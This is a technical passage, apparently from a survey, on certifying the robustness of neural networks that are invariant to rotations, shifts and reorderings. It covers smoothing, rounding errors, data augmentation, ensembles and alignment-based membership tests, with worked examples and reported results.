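The majority vote is a form of group averaging, and it takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Extra pretraining hardly helped the original design, which reached 56.3% accuracy on average and 26.9% in the worst order. Across four sets of questions and five base models with one to eight billion parameters, Set-LLM had the higher worst-order accuracy in all 20 comparisons and the higher average accuracy in 18. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned the models separately for each set of questions, so the results don't show how well Set-LLM would work in a general-purpose assistant.

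The theorem establishes invariance (premise 2) but does not provide a robustness certificate (premise 1). For a question with four options, it guarantees the same answer for all 24 orders of the options in one prompt. If someone also certified the answer for a set of small changes to the wording, the orbit argument would extend that certificate to all 24 orders of every changed prompt.

### When smoothing preserves invariance

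With smoothing, the smoothed classifier f has to be invariant, not just the base classifier g. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that f inherits the invariance of g if smoothing adds Gaussian noise with the same variance in every entry. For a rotation t, the proof uses the fact that rotating the noise E does not change its distribution. The noisy rotated input t∘X + E therefore has the same distribution as t∘(X + E). Since g is invariant, it gives t∘(X + E) the same label as X + E, so every class has the same probability at t∘X as at X. The same argument works for reflections and reorderings. It is simpler for a shift, because t∘X + E and t∘(X + E) are the same matrix.

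The theorem can fail when the noise is unequal. Suppose the input is a single point in the plane, and g returns "near" if the point is less than 1 from the origin and "far" otherwise, so g is exactly invariant to rotation. Add noise with standard deviation 0.8 in the horizontal direction only. At (0.9, 0), the noisy point is near with probability 0.54, so f returns "near". A quarter turn moves the input to (0, 0.9), where any horizontal shift of more than 0.44 makes the point far. The probability of "near" drops to 0.41, so f returns "far".

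Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, generalize the theorem to other kinds of noise and to equivariant models. In their Proposition 3, the smoothed model inherits the symmetry of the base model if two conditions hold:

1. The noise is equivariant: transforming the noisy copies of x gives the same distribution as adding noise to the transformed x.
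2. The smoothing scheme is equivariant. This is the rule that turns the distribution of the base model's outputs into one prediction, and transforming all the outputs must transform the prediction in the same way.

Whether noise meets the first condition depends on the group. Noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every entry meets it for reorderings, whatever the distribution. These reorderings include quarter turns of a square picture, which only rearrange pixels. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, meets the condition for reorderings but is not rotationally symmetric, so the proposition does not cover rotations of a point cloud when the noise is Laplace.

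For a classifier, the second condition holds automatically if the scheme is a majority vote, because the transformations do not change the labels. It can fail for models that output vectors, for example if the scheme takes the median of each coordinate. If the base model returns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) equally often, the median is (0, 0). Rotating the three outputs by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), whose median is (0, 0.71), whereas rotating the original median gives (0, 0). To predict the forces on the atoms of a molecule, Schuchardt and colleagues instead use the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. If the group preserves distances, transforming the outputs transforms this centre in the same way.

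Both results apply to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a program estimates that classifier's probabilities from a finite sample. If two classes are almost equally likely, separate samples for X and for a rotated copy of X may give different labels. The certificate covers the ideal classifier's label, and a program that abstains when the most likely class is uncertain returns a different label with at most a small probability chosen in advance.

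### Pixels, strides and rounding

Rotating an image by most angles requires interpolation, which destroys exact invariance. Gandikota and colleagues designed a canonical map for images that measures the average direction in which brightness increases along two circles around the centre, then rotates the image until that direction points upwards. The map is exact for an ideal image with a brightness value at every point of the plane, unless the average is zero and therefore has no direction.

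On CIFAR-10 photographs, the map helped greatly but was not exact. A standard network was 94.0% accurate on upright pictures and 1.3% accurate at the worst angle. With the canonical map in training and testing, the figures were 88.0% and 68.6%. The worst-angle accuracy fell to 34.6% when the test program interpolated by copying the nearest pixel instead of blending neighbours. Gandikota and colleagues point out that interpolation artifacts are more common in artificial tests than in photographs of an object that has really turned, because the camera divides the scene into pixels only once.

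Convolutional networks lose invariance to shifts when they reduce the resolution. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so shifting the picture shifts its output. But many networks then keep only every second value. If a row alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, keeping the first, third and fifth values gives only zeros. After a shift by one pixel, the same step gives only ones, and no later pooling can remove the difference. A shift by two pixels just shifts the output by one value. A network that halves the resolution five times is therefore equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, and only if the picture wraps around at its edges or has enough empty space around the object.

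Rounding can break an invariance that holds in exact arithmetic. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Reordering the options in Set-LLM changes the order of such additions, and the small differences build up from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained in bfloat16 but had to evaluate in 32-bit arithmetic, where their tests showed no inconsistencies. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it assumes exact arithmetic. Taking a maximum, as PointNet does in its pooling step, involves no rounding.

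The size of the rounding error depends on the network's weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows this for robustness certificates. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic. For ordinarily trained networks, a search at the usual radii found no certified test image that rounding made vulnerable. Murray then added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the network's accuracy stayed at about 98%. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers caused rounding errors, and 24 of the 9,549 certified images had a nearby image with a different label. Large intermediate values could break invariance to reordering in the same way, so a network can't be presumed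 safe just because it normally runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

### What survives approximate invariance

A network that is only nearly invariant can still support an orbit-based certificate if its margin is large enough. Let s_k(x) be the score of class k, and suppose that no transformation changes any score by more than δ:

|s_k(t∘Z) − s_k(Z)| ≤ δ for every class k, every Z in B and every t in the group.

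Suppose also that throughout B the score of class y exceeds every other score by more than 2δ. Then for every other class k,

s_y(t∘Z) ≥ s_y(Z) − δ > s_k(Z) + δ ≥ s_k(t∘Z).

So y also has the highest score at t∘Z, and the label is the same on the orbit of every member of B. The factor of 2 is necessary because a transformation could lower one score by δ and raise the other by δ. For example, if δ = 0.06, scores of 0.55 and 0.45 could become 0.49 and 0.51, which would change the label. If δ = 0, the rule reduces to the original orbit argument.

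In a Lipschitz certificate, the correction comes off the margin, so the radius becomes (margin − 2δ) / (√2 · L). With a margin of 1 and L = 1, a δ of 0.1 reduces it from 0.71 to 0.57. For randomized smoothing, the scores are the class probabilities, and the winning probability must stay above ½ + δ instead of ½. The radius is then

r = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(½ + δ)).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.58. A small failure of invariance therefore reduces the radius only slightly, provided that someone has proved the bound on that failure.

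That proof must cover every Z in B, since an attacker can perturb the input before transforming it. It must also cover the whole group. If δ bounds the effect of turning an input by one degree, a half turn may change the scores by up to 180δ. The largest change found in a set of test cases is not a bound, for the same reason that a CLEVER score is not a certificate.

A proof is feasible for rounding errors. Murray bounds how far each computed score can be from its exact value at any input in the ball, and requires the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz term by enough to absorb these errors. If each computed score is within e of the exact one and the exact network is invariant, the computed scores at Z and t∘Z differ by at most 2e. The same kind of bound therefore gives δ = 2e, and a computed margin above 4e is enough. The rotated coordinates are also rounded, so the stored cloud lies slightly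 off the orbit. For the chair in 32-bit arithmetic, the discrepancy is a few millionths, which one can subtract from the certified radius.

Interpolation causes much larger errors. The drop in accuracy on photographs with the canonical map means that at least 19% of them changed from a correct label to a wrong one at some angle. For each of these, δ must be at least half the margin, so the rule can't certify it.

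## Why training on transformed data does not supply the premise

Developers who want a network to ignore rotation usually rely on data augmentation rather than proving that it does. For example, they might add twenty randomly rotated copies of each chair in a collection of 10,000, keeping the same label. The trained network often gives the same label at nearly every angle, which closely resembles premise 2.

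The word "augment" adds to the confusion, because an orbit-based certificate also augments something with transformed copies. The two methods enlarge different things.

| | Data augmentation | Orbit-based certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The training set | The set of inputs that a proof covers |
| When | Before or during training | After training, once a certificate for the original region exists |
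| Transformed inputs involved | Finitely many, all of which the program computes | Every member of every orbit, often infinitely many, without computing any |
| Effect on the network | Changes its weights | None |
| What follows | The network will probably do better on transformed inputs | The prediction is the same throughout the enlarged region |

### What a low training loss leaves open

Suppose all the training chairs face the same way, and a developer adds copies of each chair rotated in steps of 10 degrees. After training, the loss is zero on all 36 versions of every chair. This fixes the network's output only at those 36 angles. For example, if θ is the chair's angle, we could add a large multiple of sin²(18θ) to the score for the class "table". The training loss would still be zero, because the added term is zero at every multiple of 10 degrees. But the term reaches its maximum at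 5 degrees, where the network would classify the chair as a table.

Drawing a new random angle at every training step removes the fixed gaps, but the loss is still an average, so it can be low even if the network fails on a narrow range of angles. Suppose the network misclassifies each chair only within a window 0.36 degrees wide. A random rotation has a one in a thousand chance of landing in that window, so accuracy on randomly rotated chairs is 99.9%, but accuracy is zero when each chair is shown at its worst angle.

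Unseen inputs are a bigger problem than unseen angles. Premise 2 concerns every Z in the certified ball, almost none of which are in the training set. Even a proof that the label is constant on the orbit of every training example would not cover the rest. According to *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), a network can learn to classify a whole orbit correctly without becoming genuinely invariant, and what it learns depends so strongly on the input data that it is unreliable when the data change. The experiments in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022), however, suggest that learned invariance carries over mildly to unfamiliar kinds of data, though the paper considers equivariant architectures safer where invariance is critical.

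Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, develop a theory of augmentation that also concerns averages. They start from a known bound on the expected generalization gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the loss on the training set, averaged again over possible training sets. For losses between 0 and 1 the gap is at most

√(I / 2m),

where m is the number of training examples and I measures how much information about them the learned weights retain. With m = 50,000 and I = 1,000, the bound is 0.1. For augmented data, Bouyahia and colleagues add one term for how far the transformations shift the data distribution and another for how sensitive the result is to the choice of transformations. Stronger transformations make the weights depend less on individual examples but increase the other two terms, which would explain why moderate augmentation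 often works best. But a gap of 0.1 still leaves room for many errors on new inputs, and the bound gives no information about which inputs those are.

### Rotated and shifted photographs

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how far average and worst-case accuracy can differ after augmentation. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. For each test image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination.

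They tested standard training, augmentation with random rotations and shifts from the same range, and a method they call worst-of-10. For each training image, worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss. The networks are of the kind used in 2017, so the figures don't describe current image models.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Random transformation | Worst of 775 |
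|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
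| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the augmented network did slightly better on randomly transformed photographs than on unaltered ones, but its worst-case accuracy was 32 points lower. Anyone testing it with random rotations would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to ignore them. On ImageNet, augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points. On the handwritten digits, it nearly solved the problem. The benefit therefore varies widely between tasks and has to be measured for each one.

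Even the worst-case accuracy in the last column is only an upper bound on the true figure. The grid moves in steps of 2 degrees and, for ImageNet, 12 pixels, so a network that classifies a photograph correctly at all 775 grid points may still misclassify it between them. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network don't form one continuous range, so correct classifications at two neighbouring angles are weak evidence about the angles between them.

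An attack that followed the gradient of the loss for 200 steps left the augmented CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy, 27 points higher than the grid search did. The attack gets stuck on the many shallow peaks in the loss as the angle and shift vary. Engstrom and colleagues also combined the rotations and shifts with small changes to the pixels, and the resulting drops in accuracy roughly added up. An orbit-based certificate has to cover inputs with both kinds of change.

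### Reordered demonstrations

Augmentation could in principle show a model every order of a few items in a prompt. It cannot do the same for rotations, which are infinite in number, so incomplete coverage might explain the failures there. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that contain several demonstrations, or worked examples of the task, before the question. The order of the demonstrations carries no meaning, but it affects the answer. With Llama-3-8B, an open language model, choosing the worst order cut the quality score to half its average or less for more than 50% of the prompts in one task and more than 80% in another. A model provider would find this attack hard to detect, because every demonstration is genuine and unaltered.

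Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,950 examples from 13 tasks and tested it on 100 examples from each of four other tasks. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with randomly shuffled demonstrations, and their method, PEARL. In PEARL, a second network learns to propose demonstration orders that raise the language model's loss, and the language model trains on those orders. The two networks are trained in alternation, and the second is not needed after training. The scores below measure overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 100. The researchers found the worst order for each prompt by exhaustive search.

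| Fine-tuning | Two demonstrations, average order | Two, worst order | Four demonstrations, average order | Four, worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3 | 49.4 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled | 57.5 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

Shuffling, which is plain data augmentation, raised the worst-order score with four demonstrations by 1.2 points and lowered the average by 2. Orders missing from the training set, to which Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary training, can't fully explain the shuffled result. Four demonstrations have only 24 orders, so 1,950 shuffled prompts would include each order about 80 times. The model probably learned to cope with reordering on the prompts it saw but did not carry this over to new tasks.

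Training against difficult orders, as PEARL does, worked much better and also improved the average score. Like other adversarial training, it gives no guarantee, and PEARL's score with four demonstrations is still 23.5 points lower on the worst order than on average. A model that is invariant by construction, such as Set-LLM, has no such gap.

### Where augmentation matched a guaranteed model

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) argues for built-in symmetry, but it contains the comparison most favourable to augmentation. Wang proves that an exactly equivariant world model has the same prediction error at every transformed copy of a situation, provided the real system has the same symmetry and the transformations preserve distances in the model's internal representation. Experiment 10 tests whether augmentation achieves the same result more easily.

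The first half uses PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block around a flat surface. Away from the walls, rotating the whole scene rotates everything that happens next. Wang trained models on scenes within 50 degrees of one orientation, had them predict ten steps ahead, and divided their error outside this range by their error inside it. The equivariant model's ratio was 1.00. An ordinary network's was between 1.84 and 2.75 over three training runs, but adding rotated copies to its training data brought the ratio down to between 0.93 and 1.02. Wang concedes that augmentation matches the certificate on a single orbit of this kind. However, each error is a mean over many test scenes, so the error on an individual scene could still rise at some angles and fall at others.

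The second half replaces rotations with combinations of simpler transformations. The state is a list of six entries, and an action flips the signs of any subset of them, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The equivariant model was trained on only seven actions, the six single flips and no flip at all, and then predicted all 64 with a relative squared error of about 10⁻³², which is rounding error. An ordinary network trained on the same seven actions had an error of 0.59 when all six signs flipped. When augmented with more combinations, about half of the total, the ordinary network generalized well to the rest, but its error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁴.

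The gap between 10⁻³² and 10⁻⁴ is less significant than it looks. The equivariant model multiplies each entry by a factor that depends only on whether that entry flips, so it just has to learn that the factor is −1 for a flip and 1 otherwise. Few real tasks suit an architecture this well. Also, a relative squared error of 10⁻⁴ is an error of about 1% in size, which is good enough for many purposes.

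The approximate symmetry a network learns from transformed data may not be good enough for long predictions. Wang shows that in the worst case a small departure from symmetry grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the system doubles deviations at every step, a departure of 1% exceeds 100% after seven steps. Wang also proves a converse to the first theorem, that a model must be equivariant if its one-step error is constant along orbits for every equivariant system it might have to predict. Only equivariant models are therefore guaranteed in advance to have constant error along orbits. An augmented network may be equivariant, but someone has to verify that separately.

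### What augmentation does well

Augmentation works with any architecture and any transformation a program can apply, such as rotating a photograph by 10 degrees with interpolation. Bouyahia and colleagues point to recent work on protein folding and the three-dimensional shapes of molecules that replaced built-in invariance with augmentation. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) also mention the example of AlphaFold 3, a leading model for predicting protein structure.

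A canonical map weakens this argument somewhat, because it too leaves the main network unchanged. In *CP²*, van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers (2025) tested a pretrained network that outlines objects in photographs. Its score fell from 47.8 on the original pictures to 12.8 on pictures turned by multiples of 90 degrees. When a small additional network first turned each picture upright, the score was 43.5 on both the original and the turned pictures. This avoided retraining the large network, which augmentation would have required, but it lowered the score on the original pictures by 4.3 points.

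Changing the training objective can help further. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports gains from penalizing a network when its output changes under the worst transformation found during training. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* found that such a penalty gives invariance close to that of a network with invariance built in, even when the data shift severely. However, the network may achieve this by becoming less sensitive to every change in its input.

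Training can also make a network easier to certify, which is probably its most useful contribution to a robustness proof. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) put a verifier into the training loop. Existing verifiers for rotation and scaling were too slow for this, so the researchers built one 60 to 42,600 times faster. Training this way gave the highest certified robustness to such transformations of any deterministic method at the time. The verifier still has to prove robustness for each image after training.

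Randomized smoothing also requires more than training. Training the base classifier on noisy copies makes it better at recognizing noisy inputs, which raises p. With σ = 0.5, an increase in p from 0.90 to 0.99 extends the certified radius from 0.64 to 1.16, but establishing that radius takes sampling at test time and the theorem. Similarly, a network that has learned to be nearly invariant could satisfy the margin rule for approximate invariance, but only after someone has proved a bound δ on how much its scores change.

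### Ensembles that become equivariant in the limit

Under certain conditions, augmentation does produce exact symmetry in an ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks trained from different random weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that if the training data contain every transformed copy of each example under a finite group, the average over infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant. This holds at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training set. The individual networks need not be equivariant.

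A model with a single weight, f(x) = w·x, shows that trained models can be invariant on average even when hardly any individual model is. The group contains only the identity and the reflection that turns x into −x, so f is invariant only if w = 0. The starting weight is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes w and −w equally likely. If the training data contain −x with the same label whenever they contain x, two models that start with opposite weights keep opposite weights throughout training. If one weight reaches 0.3, the other reaches −0.3. The average weight over all starting values therefore stays at zero, even though hardly any individual weight is zero.

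*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width, infinite groups such as all rotations about a point, and ordinary training with random transformations. The distribution of starting weights must be symmetric, and the architecture must not favour a direction. A convolutional network whose filters use an asymmetric set of pixels, for example, fails the second condition. For single networks, Nordenfors and Flinth show that augmentation combined with regularization can make the trained model equivariant. Their theorem would supply premise 2 for any network that met its conditions exactly, but a low training loss does not show that a network meets them.

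The ensemble theorems concern the average over all possible starting weights, and a user can train only finitely many networks. In the one-weight example, the average of ten random weights is almost never exactly zero. The output of a finite ensemble therefore differs slightly between x and its transformed copies, and an orbit-based certificate needs a bound on that difference. Gerken and Kessel derive one for infinitely wide networks. Let V be the variance of the members' outputs at an input. The average of M members is within e of the ideal average, with probability at least 1 − α, if

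M > (2V / e²) · ln(1 / (√π · α)).

For V = 1, e = 0.1 and α = 0.001, this requires 1,268 networks, and halving e quadruples the number. As with rounding errors, the winning class must lead by more than 4e, which is 0.4 for e = 0.1.

This bound is not enough for a certificate. It applies to one input at a time, but the certified ball contains infinitely many inputs, each with its own orbit. It also assumes infinite width. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* drops that assumption but leaves the error of a finite ensemble to future work.

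Continuous groups add another error in Gerken and Kessel's setting, because a finite training set can't contain every rotation. They prove that rotating the input then changes the ideal average by at most C·d, where d is the largest distance from any rotation to the nearest one in the training data and C depends on the input. With 16 evenly spaced rotations, d is about 0.2. The bound works as a certificate only if someone can compute C for every input in the ball.

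In experiments, finite ensembles came close to invariance without reaching it. Gerken and Kessel trained networks on small pictures of clothing, rotated in steps of 90 degrees, and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave 3.41 of the four orientations the same label as the upright digit, and an ensemble of 100 networks gave 3.85 the same label. With 16 orientations, the averages were 12.77 and 15.24. A network with built-in rotational symmetry averaged 15.08, also short of 16, because interpolation breaks its symmetry.

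In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, an ensemble of 1,000 networks trained on digits gave the same label as the upright picture to an average of 3.97 of the four orientations for new digits and 3.89 for CIFAR-10 photographs. These counts include the upright picture itself, so the second figure means that nearly 4% of the turned photographs got a different label. Group averaging gives exact invariance here with four runs instead of 1,000. For a small group, an ensemble is therefore an inefficient way to get symmetry, and it makes most sense for users who want one anyway, for example to estimate how uncertain a prediction is.

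## Describing and checking an infinite region

An enlarged certified region usually contains infinitely many inputs, but nobody has to list them, because one certified ball of radius r around the clean input X determines the whole region. Whether a particular input X′ belongs to the region is a separate question. To answer it, one aligns X′ with X as closely as the group allows and measures the distance that remains. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that f(X′) = f(X) whenever

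min ‖t∘X′ − X‖ < r,

where the minimum runs over all transformations t in the group. The proof is short. If some t brings X′ within r of X, then t∘X′ lies in the certified ball, and undoing t turns it back into X′. So X′ is a transformed copy of a certified input. The minimum is the action-induced distance between X′ and X.

The test requires both X and X′, so it is mainly useful for analyzing attacks or measuring certified accuracy. A deployed classifier that receives X′ from an attacker doesn't have X but doesn't need it, because the guarantee covers every input within the region that the attacker could have made from X.

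### The best alignment for each group

For shifts, let Δ = X′ − X. Adding the same vector to every row of X′ adds it to every row of Δ, and the sum of squares is smallest when that vector cancels the column means. The remaining distance is

‖Δ − 1Δ̄‖,

where Δ̄ is the row of column means and 1Δ̄ repeats it N times. This is the subtraction that revealed the attack on two points on a line to be almost entirely a shift.

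Finding the best rotation is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Expanding the square gives

‖X′Rᵀ − X‖² = ‖X′‖² + ‖X‖² − 2·tr(RM), with M = X′ᵀX,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on R, so the best rotation makes tr(RM) as large as possible. M has only D rows and D columns, which makes it a 3 × 3 matrix even for a chair with 1,024 points. Its singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ, splits it into two orthogonal matrices, U and Vᵀ, and a diagonal matrix S with entries s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_D ≥ 0. Choosing R = VUᵀ cancels the orthogonal matrices and gives tr(RM) = s₁ + … + s_D, the largest possible value.

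However, VUᵀ can be a reflection, in which case its determinant is −1. The rotation formula therefore includes a correction:

R = V · diag(1, …, 1, det(VUᵀ)) · Uᵀ.

If the determinant is −1, the correction subtracts the smallest singular value instead of adding it. For example, let X have the points (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let X′ be its mirror image, (2, 0) and (0, −1). The singular values of M are 4 and 1. Without the correction, the formula returns a reflection and a distance of 0, but the best true rotation leaves a distance of 2. A classifier that ignores rotations but not reflections may give the two clouds different labels, so leaving out the correction could produce a false certificate.

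If the model is also invariant to reflections, R = VUᵀ is correct. If it is invariant to shifts and rotations, one centres both clouds before finding the rotation.

Finding the reordering of X′ that is closest to X is an assignment problem. The squared distance between two clouds is a sum over their rows, so matching row n of X′ with row m of X adds ‖X′ₙ − Xₘ‖² to the total, however the other rows are matched. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total in a number of steps that grows with N³, or roughly a billion for 1,024 points, whereas trying every order would take 1,024! comparisons.

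### A rotation worked through

Let X have the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Rotating both points by a quarter turn and then moving one of them by 0.1 gives X′, with rows (0.1, 1) and (0, −1). The row differences are (−0.9, 1) and (1, −1), so the distance between the matrices is √3.81, or about 1.95. This is about three times the radius of 0.64 from the earlier examples.

Here M has the rows (0.1, 0) and (2, 0), and its singular values are √4.01, or about 2.0025, and 0. Since the second is zero, the determinant correction makes no difference. The squared norms of X′ and X are 2.01 and 2, so the aligned distance is

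√(2.01 + 2 − 2 · 2.0025) = √0.005 ≈ 0.07.

X′ therefore lies well inside the enlarged region. The optimal rotation turns the pair back by 87.1 degrees. Turning it back by exactly 90 degrees would restore one point and leave the other 0.1 away. This is slightly worse overall but still proves that the label is the same.

If the classifier also ignores shifts, the distance drops to about 0.002, because only the gap between the two points then matters. The attacker has changed that gap from 2 to 2.0025.

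### When the best alignment is too hard to find

The alignment problem becomes much harder for a classifier that ignores shifts, rotations and reorderings all at once. This problem is known as point cloud registration, and Schuchardt and Günnemann note that it has no efficiently computable solution. If we knew which point of X′ corresponds to which point of X, the singular value decomposition would give the rotation, and if we knew the rotation, the Hungarian algorithm would give the correspondence. When we know neither, we can guess a rotation and then alternate between updating the correspondence and the rotation. Neither step increases the distance, but the process can stop before reaching the smallest possible distance. With a chair, for example, it may stop at a quarter turn where the four legs coincide but the back is on the wrong side.

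A test that uses an imperfect alignment can miss inputs that are in the region, but it never wrongly includes one. Any transformation that brings X′ within r of X proves that X′ is in the region, even if a better one exists. If the best alignment found leaves a distance above r, the test is inconclusive, because X′ may still be in the region.

Graphs have a similar difficulty. Renumbering the nodes moves the rows and columns of the adjacency matrix together, so how well one node matches another depends on where its neighbours go, and the Hungarian algorithm no longer applies. The graph edit distance is the smallest number of insertions and deletions of nodes and edges that turns one graph into another, whatever the numbering. Computing it is NP-hard. Turning a graph with n nodes and m edges into a single ring through n nodes, which has n edges, takes at least m − n edits, because each edit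 removes at most one edge. Exactly m − n edits are enough only when every edit deletes an edge, which is possible if and only if the graph already contains the ring. Computing the edit distance would therefore determine whether a graph contains a ring through all its nodes, which is the NP-complete Hamiltonian cycle problem.

The guarantee holds even if it is hard to check which graphs it covers. Suppose a graph classifier ignores the numbering of nodes, and someone has certified its prediction against any three edge changes. The prediction then holds for every graph that some renumbering brings within three edge changes of the original. Establishing this doesn't require computing an edit distance, just as certifying a ball doesn't require measuring every point in it. The hard computation arises only when checking whether a given graph belongs to the region. Even then, a single suitable renumbering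 proves that it does, and an attacker who made the graph already knows one.

### One confidence level for the whole orbit

A smoothing certificate fails if the estimated lower bound on the winning class's probability p exceeds the true p. Under exact invariance, all copies of X share the same p, so there is only one possible error and no need for a union bound.

*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* relies on the same argument for world models, and it also measures how far trained models depart from exact symmetry. Let δ be the typical error of a one-step prediction and λ the rate at which errors grow. The estimated error after H steps is

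δ · (1 + e^λ + … + e^((H−1)λ)),

and the trust horizon is the largest H for which this stays within a chosen tolerance. With δ = 1, λ = 0.2 and a tolerance of 5, the estimate is 3.7 after three steps and 5.5 after four, so the horizon is three steps.

Both δ and λ are estimates, so the study calibrates the curve. For each calibration run, it finds the smallest factor, at least 1, by which the curve must be multiplied so that the certified horizon does not exceed the measured one. It then multiplies the curve for every new run by the 1 − α quantile of these factors. If the new run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs, its certified horizon is safe with probability at least 1 − α. If the symmetry is exact, this guarantee holds for the whole orbit.

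In 50 audits, the certified horizon was never longer than the measured one, so the failure rate is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The median certified horizon was two thirds of the measured one, so the method avoided failures without making the certified horizons trivially short.

The trained models were only approximately symmetric. Over 14 audits, transforming the scene changed the prediction error by a median of 1.1% and by at most 4.1%. The study also derives a correction for this asymmetry. For a model that neither amplifies nor damps errors, the correction adds about η_E + H·η_f to the estimated error, plus a term for any asymmetry in the target. Here η_E bounds the encoder's departure from symmetry, and η_f bounds the predictor's departure per step. For the three-dimensional models, the encoder's departure was about 10⁻⁴ in a test with random transformations, but this is a measurement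 rather than a proved bound.

How much calibration data symmetry saves depends on the task. In a flat, circular arena, an ordinary network and an augmented one were as safe over the whole orbit as the equivariant model, even though each had calibration data from only one range of orientations. The augmented model was the least sensitive to orientation. In a three-dimensional task with objects on a table, gravity leaves only rotations about the vertical axis as a symmetry. All three equivariant models were safe in this task after calibration on one of eight ranges of angles. One ordinary network gave unsafe horizons in 40% of cases after the same calibration, and in 11% after calibration on four ranges. A second ordinary network was safe but certified shorter horizons, and a third failed in training. The percentages are rough because there were so few networks.

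### Covering an orbit with finitely many balls

If a model is not exactly invariant, one can certify many balls along the orbit and check that they leave no gaps. For example, rotating a two-dimensional point cloud of norm 10, slightly below the MNIST average, by an angle θ moves its coordinate matrix a distance of 20 · sin(θ/2). With one certificate at every whole degree, each rotated copy is within half a degree of a certified centre, or a distance of 0.087. So 360 certificates with radii above that distance cover every rotation of the clean cloud, if they all certify the same label. If the model is exactly invariant, one certificate with any positive radius is enough.

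The remaining radius protects against other perturbations. If every ball has a radius of 0.64, an attacker can perturb the cloud by up to 0.55 and rotate it by any angle without changing the label. With wider steps, 50 balls of this size only just cover the rotations and leave almost no radius for other perturbations.

With smoothing, each ball needs its own samples, so 360 balls at 100,000 samples each require 36 million runs of the network. The 360 estimates can fail separately, so by the union bound, keeping the total error probability at 0.001 requires each certificate to have an error probability below 0.000003. For p near 0.9, this stricter requirement shortens the radius by less than 1%, so the main burden is the number of runs.

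The number of balls needed grows quickly with the dimension of the group. Suppose the chair's 1,024 points lie at a typical distance of half a metre from every axis through its centre. For rotations about the vertical axis alone, 79 balls of radius 0.64 are enough. Covering all rotations in space, which have three degrees of freedom, takes at least 290,000 of these balls, based on a comparison of volumes. Including reorderings would multiply this by an enormous factor.

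Checking transformations one by one works best when the set of transformations is finite, such as the four quarter turns of a picture. According to *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest verifiers for geometric changes evaluated the network at a finite list of transformations. To cover a continuous range of angles, each checked angle would also need a radius within which the result holds.

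### Linear bounds over a range of angles

Other verifiers check a whole interval of angles at once. To compute each pixel of a rotated picture, a program finds the point in the original that rotates to that position and blends the four pixels around it. As the angle changes, each pixel's brightness follows a complicated curve, which the verifier bounds above and below with simpler curves.

The crudest enclosure gives each pixel a fixed range of brightness. This includes many images that no rotation could produce, such as one with every pixel at its darkest. A tighter enclosure draws one straight line below and one above the curve of each pixel's brightness against rotation angle. Since the lines for all pixels depend on the same angle, the verifier keeps some information about which pixels brighten while others darken.

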